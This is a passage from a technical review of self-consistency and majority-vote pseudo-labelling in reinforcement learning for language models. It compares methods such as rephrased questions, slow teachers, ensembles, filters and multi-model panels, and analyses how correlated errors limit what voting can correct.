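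Ding also tried a remedy that needs no outside information, a bonus for variety in the answers pooled across a batch. With a weight of at least 0.5, as the theory predicted, the bonus stopped the network from giving every input the same answer. This happened in none of 24 runs, compared with seven of eight without the bonus. Accuracy still fell to about chance. The networks ended up confident and gave both answers about equally often, but they followed an arbitrary rule unrelated to the sums. Once the bonus blocked the strongest shared direction, the next strongest dominated. Checking only for repeated answers would have missed this failure.

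### What a longer run would decide

Although their conclusions differ, both accounts attribute the danger to directions that many problems share, and neither treats the number of wrong labels as decisive. They also agree about the beginning of training. In Ding's model, the pushes on the shared parameter cancel at first and leave only noise, so measuring gradients at that point would show incoherent errors, as Wilson and colleagues found.

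Wilson and colleagues disagree with Ding about what happens next. They add up the errors as they occur, whereas Ding includes a feedback loop in which a small shared shift changes the next vote and the new labels enlarge the shift. The cosine of 0.03 between the errors of different steps could be a harmless constant or an early stage of that growth.

Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, in batches large enough for errors to cancel. But in Ding's theory, a larger stock of problems gives the shared direction more time to grow, and batch size matters little. In the simulations, making the batch 16 times larger raised the critical number of problems by a factor of only 2.2.

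The results from He and colleagues favour Ding on the number of problems. But they used batches of 32, and Wilson and colleagues found that, on the same model, the shared part of the gold signal overtakes the part specific to each problem at a batch size of roughly 43. The runs by He and colleagues therefore don't test cancellation under the conditions it needs.

A fair test would extend the paired runs of Wilson and colleagues from 20 steps to well over 1,000, the point by which even He and colleagues' most stable settings had collapsed. It would keep the batch at 256, use training sets from a few hundred problems to the full 29,000, and include a model from outside the Qwen family. It would track the alignment between errors at different steps. If Wilson and colleagues' findings also hold for long runs, the alignment will stay near 0.03 and accuracy will hold. Under Ding's theory, the alignment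 will climb before the answers converge in large training sets, but the climb will stop early in small ones. If the alignment rises only after accuracy has begun to fall, it is a symptom of a collapse that has some other cause.

Ding proposes first running a less demanding experiment: measuring the couplings in a small pretrained language model and checking whether they predict the training-set size at which the model collapses.

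## Varied prompts and altered copies of one model

Several groups have tried to correct the majority vote using only the model that produces it, without a second model or an answer key. They hope that a wrong majority answer often depends on something accidental, such as the wording of the question or the model's parameters at one training step. If so, when the same model answers again under different conditions, its wrong answers should vary while the right answer keeps its votes.

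### Errors that depend on the wording

A model's error can depend on how a question is worded. Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers lie "between 1 and 20", and the intended answer excludes both ends. A model that includes them will give the same wrong number on most samples, but it may answer correctly if the question says "greater than 1 and less than 20".

A model that fails to reverse an inequality when it multiplies by a negative number will make that mistake whether the question is about trains or prices. The false rule is in its parameters, which it uses for every version of the question, so rewording the question only produces a second majority for the same wrong answer.

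*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method based on rephrasing. Before training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites every problem with new wording and a new real-world setting, under instructions to keep the answer unchanged. In each round, the model being trained generates eight responses to each version of the problem. The majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other.

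In the earlier example, the model gives one particular wrong answer 55% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time. If the error depends on wording, the rewritten problem might produce the right answer 60% of the time and the wrong one 20%. One full update with β = 1 then raises the right answer to 59% on the original problem. In the same round, the rewritten problem gets the wrong label, so its right answer drops to 45% and its wrong answer rises to 40%. But the right answer now leads on both problems, so both labels are correct from the next round on.

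If the model makes the same error however a problem is worded, the same wrong answer wins the vote on both versions. Each version's vote then provides that answer as the label for the other, so training makes it more common, just as it does under plain voting.

### Rephrasing in practice

How much rephrasing can help therefore depends on how many false majorities depend on a problem's wording. One could measure this directly by taking a separate vote on each of several rewrites of every problem and counting how often the same wrong answer wins every vote. The training results provide only indirect evidence.

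Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set for 170 to 220 steps. Their method scored 81.2% on MATH-500, compared with 79.8% for plain voting and 82.6% for gold labels. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it scored 50.2%, compared with 46.8% for plain voting.

The rewrites also double the amount of training data, so Zhang and colleagues ran plain voting on the original and rewritten problems together, with each problem labeled by the vote on its own answers. The Qwen model then scored 80.2% and the Llama model 48.0%. The extra data explains about a third of the gain for each model, and exchanging the labels explains the rest. The differences are small (one point on MATH-500 is five problems), and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the Llama model did slightly better without the exchange.

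The rephrasing method collapsed on a harder training set, the roughly 14,000 English problems of DAPO-17k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rewrites changed these problems too little. A large Qwen model rated the rewritten MATH problems 9% more complex in sentence structure than the originals, but the rewritten DAPO problems only 4% more complex. It's also possible that on harder problems more of the errors come from missing skill, which rewording a problem can't supply. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

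The method also depends on a good rewriter, so it is less self-contained than it looks. With Qwen3-8B as the rewriter, the trained model's MATH-500 score fell to 79.2%, just below plain voting, although its GSM8K score stayed well above plain voting. Qwen3-1.7B produced usable rewrites for only 27% of the problems.

Other groups found smaller gains. Ye and colleagues used the best checkpoint of any baseline that collapsed. In their comparison, rephrasing beat plain voting by 2.1 points on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaged over nine benchmarks, but lost by 0.4 points on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and by 0.2 on Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the benefit in the original experiments may therefore come from delaying collapse, which matters less if the trainer can use gold labels to pick the best checkpoint.

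### A slowly updated teacher

The second version of the method leaves the question alone and takes the labels from an older state of the model. A copy called the teacher writes eight samples for each problem, and their majority answer becomes the pseudo-label for the student, the copy in training. After each step the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

teacher_new = α·teacher_old + (1 − α)·student

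The weight α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during the run, so the teacher follows the student more and more slowly. Under this schedule, the original model still accounts for about a fifth of the teacher after 330 steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, it would account for less than 1%.

The delay weakens the feedback loop between votes and labels in Ding's theory. But when the majority answer to a problem is wrong, the teacher starts with the same wrong answer as the student and supplies it as the label. The student becomes more confident in that answer, and eventually the teacher does too. Any correction has to come from what the model learns on other problems.

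Zhang and colleagues tracked the accuracy of the pseudo-labels during training, and thus the share of false majorities. For Qwen3-4B-Base on the DAPO problems, label accuracy stayed at about 25% with a teacher that never changed. It rose steadily with the slowly updated teacher, while under plain voting it rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero. This is good evidence that the slowly updated teacher does more than preserve the starting labels, at least over the 300 to 330 steps of these runs.

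The same model scored 77.8% on MATH-500 with the slow teacher, 83.6% with gold labels, and 73.4% with plain voting before it collapsed. After the collapse, it scored 2.8% on MATH-500 but 52.8% on CRUX, a test of predicting what a program does, almost unchanged from 53.0%. CRUX doesn't use the answer format that the model had learned to exploit, so this result fits Ye and colleagues' finding that collapse damages the final answer much more than the reasoning.

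The paper on M-GRPO, another method with a slowly moving teacher, reported that more samples per problem delayed the collapse of voting-based training but did not prevent it.

### Suppressing the favourite answer

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, change the model's parameters for a moment instead of the question. The model first writes 16 samples. A temporary copy of it then takes one training step that lowers the probability of what the model has just written, using the loss

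−log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of each token. The loss is largest for the most confident tokens, so the step mainly suppresses the model's favourite answers. The altered copy writes another 16 samples and the trainer discards it.

Each answer now has a share p₀ of the first vote and a share p₁ of the second. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean:

H = 2·p₀·p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

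An answer needs support in both votes to score well, because the harmonic mean can't exceed twice the smaller share. In the example with shares of 55% and 35%, suppose unlearning cuts the wrong answer's share to 20% and leaves the right answer's at 35%. The wrong answer then scores 0.29 and the right one 0.35, so the label is correct. If the wrong answer keeps more than about 26% of the second vote, it still wins.

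The unlearning step suppresses the leading answer whether it is right or wrong. If the right answer had started with 55% and a wrong answer with 35%, the same step would have given the label to the wrong answer. Du and colleagues offer a proof that their rule beats majority voting, but it assumes most of its conclusion, namely that unlearning suppresses the false majority and largely spares the right answer. They acknowledge that training reinforces the error when both votes share a strong bias.

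The reward is also conservative. Samples that match the pseudo-label get 1, and samples with the original majority answer get 0.5 even if the label has changed to another answer. A correct label therefore penalizes the false majority only mildly. In the earlier group of 20 samples, with 11 for the false majority, 7 right and 2 stray mistakes, a corrected label would give the right samples an advantage of about +1.20, the false majority −0.40 and the stray mistakes −2.01.

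Du and colleagues trained three models for two passes through about 14,000 DAPO problems, roughly 220 steps. Their method averaged 50.9% over eight benchmarks on Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 50.2% for plain voting and 53.5% for gold labels. The gain was larger on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the average rose from 27.8% to 31.4%, close to the 31.5% for gold labels. When the models trained on the test problems themselves, the method beat plain voting by 1.1 to 3.3 points.

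The double vote itself contributed little on the Qwen model. Over the five benchmarks in the ablation, the full method averaged 56.3% and plain voting averaged 55.5%. When the ordinary majority of the first 16 samples replaced the double vote as the label and everything else stayed the same, the average was 56.0%. Most of the 0.8-point gain over plain voting must therefore come from the altered rewards and the choice of samples for the update.

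The strength of the unlearning step also needs tuning. Du and colleagues tried four learning rates for it, and only the one they chose beat plain voting. The others averaged 55.3%, 54.5% and 50.5%. A trainer without gold labels would have no obvious way to find the right learning rate.

### Several copies that vote together

*Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) first measures how the model's own rewards go wrong, using three metrics.

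The noise rate is the average gap between the reward a sample receives and the reward a gold label would give it. It is 0.9 in the group of 20, where only the two stray mistakes get the correct reward.

The self-feedback bias rate is 1 minus the average gap between the actual rewards and the rewards the model's own vote would give. It measures how closely the rewards follow the model's current preferences. Plain voting always has a rate of 1.

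The symmetry bias rate shows which kind of error dominates. Let FN be the reward withheld from right samples, FP the reward given to wrong samples, and a the share of samples that are right. The measure is

FN/FP − a/(1 − a)

which is zero if errors hit right and wrong samples at the same rate, and negative if they lean towards rewarding wrong answers.

Tan and colleagues varied these quantities separately by corrupting gold rewards on a synthetic set of 375,000 arithmetic problems. At the same noise rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding reward from right ones. Closer coupling to the model's own vote strengthened both good and bad updates. With real self-rewarding methods, the noise rate rose quickly during training, and the errors shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

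The remedy, called RLER, trains several copies of a model together. Each copy writes samples, the trainer averages each answer's share of the samples across copies, and the answer with the highest average becomes the pseudo-label. Each copy then trains on a different part of the problem set, which keeps the copies from becoming too alike. The reward is partly the usual 0 or 1 and partly the answer's share of the vote, so a correct answer that comes second still earns more than a rare wrong one. A selection rule removes some of the samples most likely to carry a wrong reward, and after training, the trainer merges the copies into one model.

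Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on DAPO-17k using two copies and eight samples from each, averaged 37.5% over six contest benchmarks. Training with plain voting over 16 samples reached 33.0%, and training with gold labels reached 38.9%. But the same model gained more than 20 points from random rewards in experiments by Shao and colleagues, so a score close to the gold-label result is weak evidence that the pseudo-labels are good.

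The arithmetic problems are a better test, because the model can't have memorised them. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 41.5% and reached 57.4% with plain voting, 69.2% with two copies and 71.5% with four. An ensemble with plain 0/1 rewards and no selection reached 67.6%, so voting across copies accounts for about ten of the 14 points gained over plain voting. With gold labels, the model reached 93.2%, more than 20 points above the four-copy result, so it could evidently learn to solve many of the problems it still got wrong.

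The copies apparently start from the same parameters, so they begin with the same misconceptions and can disagree only about what they have learned since. Right answers still disappeared during training. Before training, the model solved 89.2% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts. After training, that share was 75.8% for the four-copy ensemble, 60.2% with plain voting and 95.5% with gold labels.

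### Filters

A filter leaves the votes unchanged and selects which ones to use in training. It adds no new information about the answer, but it can prevent damage by leaving out unreliable labels.

The simplest filter is to abstain when the majority is weak. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Consensus Lies?* that GRPO instead pushes each sample with the winning label harder when that label has less support. If a fraction f of the samples receives the reward, each of them gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), which is +2.0 for a label with 20% of the votes and only +0.90 for one with 55%.

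The SCRL method accepts the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the second most common by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises rare answers that the model gave with unusually high uncertainty. The penalised answers were almost always wrong, which is unsurprising because most rare answers are wrong.

A false majority with 40% of the votes against 30% for the right answer fails the test, so training doesn't reinforce it. One with 55% against 35% passes both thresholds, and training strengthens it as before. Abstention therefore removes only weak false majorities, while systematic errors typically produce strong ones. The accepted labels become more accurate because the trainer has dropped the doubtful problems, so their accuracy doesn't measure how many false majorities the model still has.

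Yan and colleagues trained directly on the test problems, for 10 passes on the larger sets and 80 on the AIME problems. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 64 samples per vote, SCRL raised the average over five benchmarks from 41.4% with plain voting to 49.3%. Most of the gain came from Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, where SCRL reached 43.1% while plain voting peaked at 10.8% and then declined. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored lower on Minerva with the filter (29.5%) than without it (33.5%), because its answers were so scattered that the thresholds rejected too many of them and left little to train on.

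Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that on many problems the right answer wins some early votes and then disappears. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave the right answer in 41.1% of its samples while the winning answer was still changing often, but in only 3.3% once the winner had settled.

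For each problem, the TTRL-Guard filter records the flip rate, which is the fraction of recent steps at which the majority answer changed. When the flip rate is high, the filter reduces the reward and gives a small bonus to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If a problem was once contested but a single answer now dominates, the filter skips many of the updates on that problem.

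This helps most when two answers are nearly tied. In the example with shares of 55% and 35%, the right answer would win only about 4% of majority votes over 64 samples, so the label would seldom change and the protection would probably seldom switch on. The filter treats a false majority that leads comfortably from the start the same as a correct one.

Ye and colleagues exclude the tokens of the final answer from the update, rather than filtering the problems. They also make rewards proportional to each answer's share of the votes. To estimate the shares better, they show the model pairs of its own solutions and ask for a short final answer, which takes far less computation than writing new solutions. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way on the MATH problems averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for plain voting and 43.9% for gold labels.

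Masking stops a single answer such as "1" from spreading to every problem, which removes one source of what Wilson and colleagues call error coherence. But training still rewards answers that match a false majority, so the model still learns the reasoning that leads to them.

CoVerRL uses one model both to generate solutions and to verify them. This can catch slips, since checking a step is often easier than finding it. But a model that has learned a false rule about inequalities will probably also apply it when verifying. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, CoVerRL improved on plain voting by 3.5 points on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 1.0 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.4 on Qwen3-4B.

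### Length of training and the fate of false majorities

The table gives one comparison for each method. Scores are percentages and are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Model and training data | Benchmark | Plain voting | Method | Gold labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrased questions | Qwen3-8B-Base, 14,000 problems, 300–330 steps | MATH-500 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 86.6 |
| Slow teacher | Same | MATH-500 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 86.6 |
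| Dual Consensus | Qwen3-8B-Base, 14,000 problems, two passes | Average of 8 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |
| RLER | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 17,000 problems | Average of 6 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| SCRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the test problems, 10–80 passes | Average of 5 | 41.4 | 49.3 | – |
| TTRL-Guard | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the test problems | Average of 4 | 42.3 | 45.5 | – |
| CoVerRL | Same | Average of 4 | 42.3 | 43.3 | – |
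| Answer masking | Qwen2.5-7B, 7,500 problems | Average of 9 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The slow teacher clearly outlasted plain voting, which collapsed within the same 330 steps. It is less clear whether the slow teacher prevents collapse or only delays it, since even plain voting lasted about 1,000 steps in the best-tuned runs by He and colleagues. The best evidence for lasting stability comes from Tan and colleagues, whose ensemble improved steadily as they increased the unlabeled data from 8,000 to 1,024,000 examples.

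Lin and colleagues come closest to counting false majorities before and after training. They tracked individual problems through training with plain voting. Across three models and two benchmarks, 44.5% of problems were right throughout, 21.6% got worse, and the models learned to solve only 0.7%. These shares depend heavily on the model's strength. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems got worse for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but only 0.8% did for Qwen3-4B.

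The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the model's overall accuracy, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1% on the same benchmark. Both can be true only if the model ended up solving nearly all the other problems, or if the accuracy was measured earlier in training than the Llama figure.

Wilson and colleagues had a more hopeful result for false majorities, but they tested their model on problems it hadn't trained on. Lin and colleagues trained on the test problems themselves, so their training directly and repeatedly reinforced every false majority.

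With TTRL-Guard, the share of problems that got worse on the Llama model fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. The model initially had some success on these problems, so the reduction is evidence that the method can preserve right answers. There is much less evidence that any of these methods can overturn a wrong answer that was the most common from the start.

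## Votes across independently trained models

Models from different developers are trained on different data and often have different designs. If they also make different mistakes, the others could outvote a wrong answer that one model repeats on most of its samples.

### How much models' errors overlap

Error correlation measures how strongly two voters' errors tend to fall on the same problems. It is 0 if one voter's errors give no information about the other's, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same problems. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured it for repeated samples of one model, for three Qwen models of different sizes, and for four models from different families (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5).

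| Voters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME-2024 | AIME-2025 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samples of one model | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Models from one family | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Models from different families | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Using several models instead of one lowers the correlation on every benchmark. Using models from several families instead of one lowers the average further, but almost all of that drop comes from AIME-2024, which has only 30 problems. On three of the other four benchmarks, the Qwen models overlapped slightly less than the unrelated models, and without AIME-2024 both groups average 0.49.

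Other measurements show a clearer family effect. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) found correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 within families and 0.4 to 0.5 across them on medical exam questions, using a somewhat different scale. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them for models that check product data, although some of its pairs within a family differ only in their prompts.

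### What correlated votes are worth

A standard formula from survey statistics converts M correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose each voter is right with probability a, and any two voters have error correlation ρ. The share of voters who are right then varies from problem to problem with variance

a(1 − a)·(1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M

With n independent voters the variance would be a(1 − a)/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

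n = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

Thirty-two samples of one model with a correlation of 0.68 count as 32/22.08, or about 1.45 independent votes. Four models with a correlation of 0.47 count as 4/2.41, or about 1.66. For a given correlation ρ, the number can't exceed 1/ρ however many voters there are. That limit is 1.47 for the single model and 2.13 for the mixed panel, so the 32 samples have almost reached theirs, while a fifth or sixth model would still add a little.

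The formula describes the variance of average correctness, but the accuracy of a plurality vote also depends on which wrong answers the voters choose. If four models tend to miss the same hard problems and two of them get one right, those two win the vote when the others give different wrong answers, but only tie when the others give the same wrong answer. The effective number of votes is the same in both cases. Extra effective votes also don't help on a problem where most voters favour the same wrong answer.

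### Four models against 32 samples of one

On the 30 problems of AIME-2024, the four-model panel got 21 right (70.0%) with one answer from each model. A majority vote over 32 samples from Qwen3-235B got 13 right (43.3%), and its accuracy stopped rising after about eight samples.

Much of that gap comes from choosing Qwen as the model to resample. Liu found that removing Qwen raised the panel's score to about 77%, so Qwen was one of the weaker members on this test. In a separate experiment, a vote over just 12 samples of DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 63.3% of the same problems correctly, two problems fewer than the panel.

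A fairer comparison is between the mixed panel and the average result from resampling each of the four models in turn, because the members of both kinds of panel then have the same average accuracy. With four votes, the mixed panel was still 12.5 points ahead on AIME-2024. On AIME-2025 and GPQA, mixing models made little difference, ranging from −0.8 to +3.6 points across panel sizes.

Liu also used panels to select among existing answers. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and several methods then each chose one. For the panel method, the panel's members solved the problem themselves without seeing the candidates, and the method picked the candidate whose answer most of them shared.

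| How the answer was selected | AIME-2024 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common among the 12 | 36.7 | 95.2 | 65.4 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-235B scores its own candidates | 30.0 | 93.2 | 62.2 | 26.3 | 43.9 |
| Most support from the panel | 56.7 | 96.6 | 72.6 | 35.9 | 46.2 |
| A right candidate whenever one exists | 56.7 | 98.6 | 79.1 | 53.0 | 48.9 |

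The result on OlympiadBench, which has 674 olympiad-level mathematics problems, is more convincing than the larger gain on AIME-2024. The panel recovered about half of what a perfect selector could have gained over the majority vote, and a panel of stronger models did slightly better. It also matched or beat four reward models (networks trained to score solutions) on each of the four benchmarks where Liu tested them, although its lead over the best one on MATH-500 was within the noise. The panel again beat the majority vote on OlympiadBench when DeepSeek wrote the candidates instead, by 76.9% to 72.1%.

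Picking a pseudo-label in consensus training is the same kind of choice, so these gains should carry over to label accuracy. Liu found that panel labels could replace some gold labels in fine-tuning. But none of these comparisons includes the panel's strongest member as a selector on its own, and Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat that member when the models are very unequal.

### Errors that no vote can detect

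The shared-error floor is the share of problems on which every voter gives the same wrong answer. Voting cannot detect these errors, because the voters agree just as fully when they are all correct.

Liu derives the floor from a simple model of a panel. Each problem has its own difficulty, expressed as the probability that any given model solves it. These probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1), with the average accuracy a as its mean and a spread that produces the error correlation ρ. A model that gets a problem wrong gives one common wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer nobody else gives. For M models,

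Floor = s^M · ∏ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1

The product is the probability that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the probability that they then all give the common wrong answer.

For four models with accuracy 0.7, correlation 0.5 and a 0.5 chance that an error lands on the common wrong answer, k is 1 and the four factors are 0.3, 0.65, 0.767 and 0.825. The first factor is the first model's error rate. Each later factor is the probability that the next model is wrong given that all the earlier ones were, and it rises because each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard. All four models are wrong on 12.3% of the problems. Multiplying by 0.5⁴, the chance that all four errors land on the common wrong answer, gives a floor of about 0.0077, or one problem in 130.

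If the errors were independent, all four would be wrong on only 0.3⁴ = 0.81% of the problems, and the floor would be about 0.0005. The correlation makes undetectable errors 15 times as common.

Liu compared the formula with the real four-model panel. The predictions below use a refined version that allows several common wrong answers per problem.

| Benchmark | Number of problems | Measured floor | Predicted floor |
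| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| GPQA | 198 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 14.3% | 15.5% |

The refinement matters most for MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten answer options and wrong answers often coincide on one of several popular distractors. When the formula allowed for only one common wrong answer, it predicted a floor of 41.1%.

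Liu concludes that the floor is close to zero in mathematics and higher in science. The table only partly supports this, because OlympiadBench is a mathematics test and has a higher floor than GPQA. The zeros for AIME are also weak evidence, because even if the true floor were 5%, a set of 60 problems would show no shared error about one time in 20.

The GPQA floor consists of six problems. Liu inspected them and found that the models were right on two, where the grader had failed to recognise the form of the answer. In the other four, the models had all followed the same convention or assumption. For example, they all gave an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kJ per mole, while the answer key had the same quantity per gram. A vote among more models of this kind would presumably produce the same answer.

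The GPQA figures may be misleading. The panel answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly, far below what these models usually score, so the prompt or the strict grading probably lowered all four models' scores. A problem shared by all four would also make their errors look more correlated than they are.

A low floor doesn't mean the vote is usually right. On AIME-2024 the floor was zero, yet the panel's vote was wrong on 30% of the problems. A trainer could avoid those errors by accepting only unanimous labels. On MATH-500, the panel was unanimous on 85% of the problems and right on 99.5% of those. On MMLU-Pro, it was unanimous on 48%, but almost a third of the unanimous answers were wrong. The filter works well only when the floor is low. Measuring the floor requires gold labels, and Liu estimates that a few hundred are enough.

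### Evidence that models share mistakes

The largest study of overlap between models is less encouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models) and one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models). On Helm, when both models in a pair missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

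They then used a regression to find which pairs agree most. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to their agreement on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the architecture was known. Accuracy mattered more than developer on Helm. By the regression's estimate, two models from different companies agree on about 60% of their joint errors if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

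This is a problem when assembling a panel, because the most accurate models are the obvious candidates. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the effect, since accurate models will give the same answer when the key is wrong. Accurate models also make fewer errors, and many of those are probably on questions with one especially tempting wrong option. Neither explanation would make their agreement more useful for correcting errors.

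*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher figure. It tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, though with 15 models and four options some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

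In the worked example, raising s from 0.5 to 0.87 increases the floor from 0.8% to about 7%. The two measures differ slightly, but the calculation shows how much the floor depends on whether wrong answers coincide.

Using models from different developers also offered little protection in this test. When Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, the groups reflected ability rather than developer. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This measure, too, counts shared right answers as agreement, so strong models would look alike even if their errors were unrelated.

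The majority vote was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with an average of about 75%. The vote did not beat the four best models, whose votes counted no more than those of the weakest. A vote among those four alone might have been more accurate.

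Other panels show a similar pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another and on related tasks. On the main dataset, their average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more similar models could raise the figure to at most about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 items. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, so they all gave the same wrong answer on about 2.9% of all items. The tasks are partly matters of judgment, and answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with that majority.

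In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct, and the best of ten three-model juries was only 0.06 points better than the best single judge. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models, five of them from one family, on questions about images. On some questions, related models made the same error and outvoted the best model, which had the right answer.

| Panel | Task | Vote | Best single model |
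| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models | Colombian law | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| Kohli, 9 models | Sentence inference (MNLI) | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Kohli, 9 models | Sentence inference (SNLI) | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Kohli, 9 models | Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| *SLMJury*, best jury of 3 | Judging answers | 89.61 | 89.55 |
| *Hidden Clones*, 17 models | Questions about images | 86.70 | 86.29 |

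There are exceptions, such as the 21 judges in *SynthAVE*, which were worth only about 2.6 effective votes but together beat every individual judge.

All the tasks in the table except the image questions offer a few fixed answers, which forces wrong answers to coincide. A contest problem in mathematics usually has unlimited possible wrong answers, so mixed panels should work better for the kind of mathematics that most consensus training uses. The 4% floor on OlympiadBench suggests that some shared errors still remain in mathematics.

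Comparing a vote with the best member assumes that somebody knows which member is best. Liu argues that this is rarely known without labels, and that a vote is then safer than a random member. In practice, published test scores usually give a good idea of which member is best. A trainer with access to a much stronger model could use that model's pseudo-labels instead of a vote. The developer of the strongest model can't do this, because every outside voter it can add is weaker than the model it wants to train.

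### Choosing the voters

Turkmen and colleagues show why adding voters eventually stops helping. They consider yes-or-no questions and an unlimited number of equally accurate models, whose errors depend partly on a common difficulty factor. Even with the best possible way of combining the answers, the error rate can't fall below

Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs. For a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5 this comes to about 23%. An infinite panel would thus remove less than a quarter of the 30% error rate that each member has alone.

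Since adding more models can't solve the problem, one method tries to choose them more carefully. It adds one model at a time, picking the one whose answers give the most new information about the correct label. On medical questions, five models chosen this way had an average error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The most accurate single model had an error rate of 16.9% in one of the runs, so the panel improved on it by only about half a percentage point.

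A rule that mainly avoided models with similar answers did worse. It soon added a model with an accuracy of 66.8%, and the error rate of its panels never fell much below 17.3%. Both methods also used gold labels for 80% of the questions to estimate how informative each model was, and a trainer with that many gold labels could train on them directly.

A model can sometimes recover a right answer that lost the vote by examining the reasoning behind it. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model compare competing solutions at the points where they diverged. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the model chose the right answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% of the time on a set of contest problems. Across all problems, the gain over voting averaged about three points. The model had learned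 from examples with known correct answers, so this result also depended on gold labels.

### Training several models on their joint vote

*Wisdom of the Crowd* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLCCF, a consensus training method in which several models vote together. It trains four models from different developers at once: Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B, InternLM3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model writes 16 samples per problem, and all 64 take part in one vote. The winning answer becomes the pseudo-label for every model, and each model then updates its parameters using its own 16 samples.

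The votes don't count equally. Each model's samples carry a weight equal to its self-consistency, the share of its samples that give its most common answer. The pseudo-label is the answer with the largest weighted total:

label = the answer a that maximises Σ_n SC_n · (number of model n's samples that answer a)

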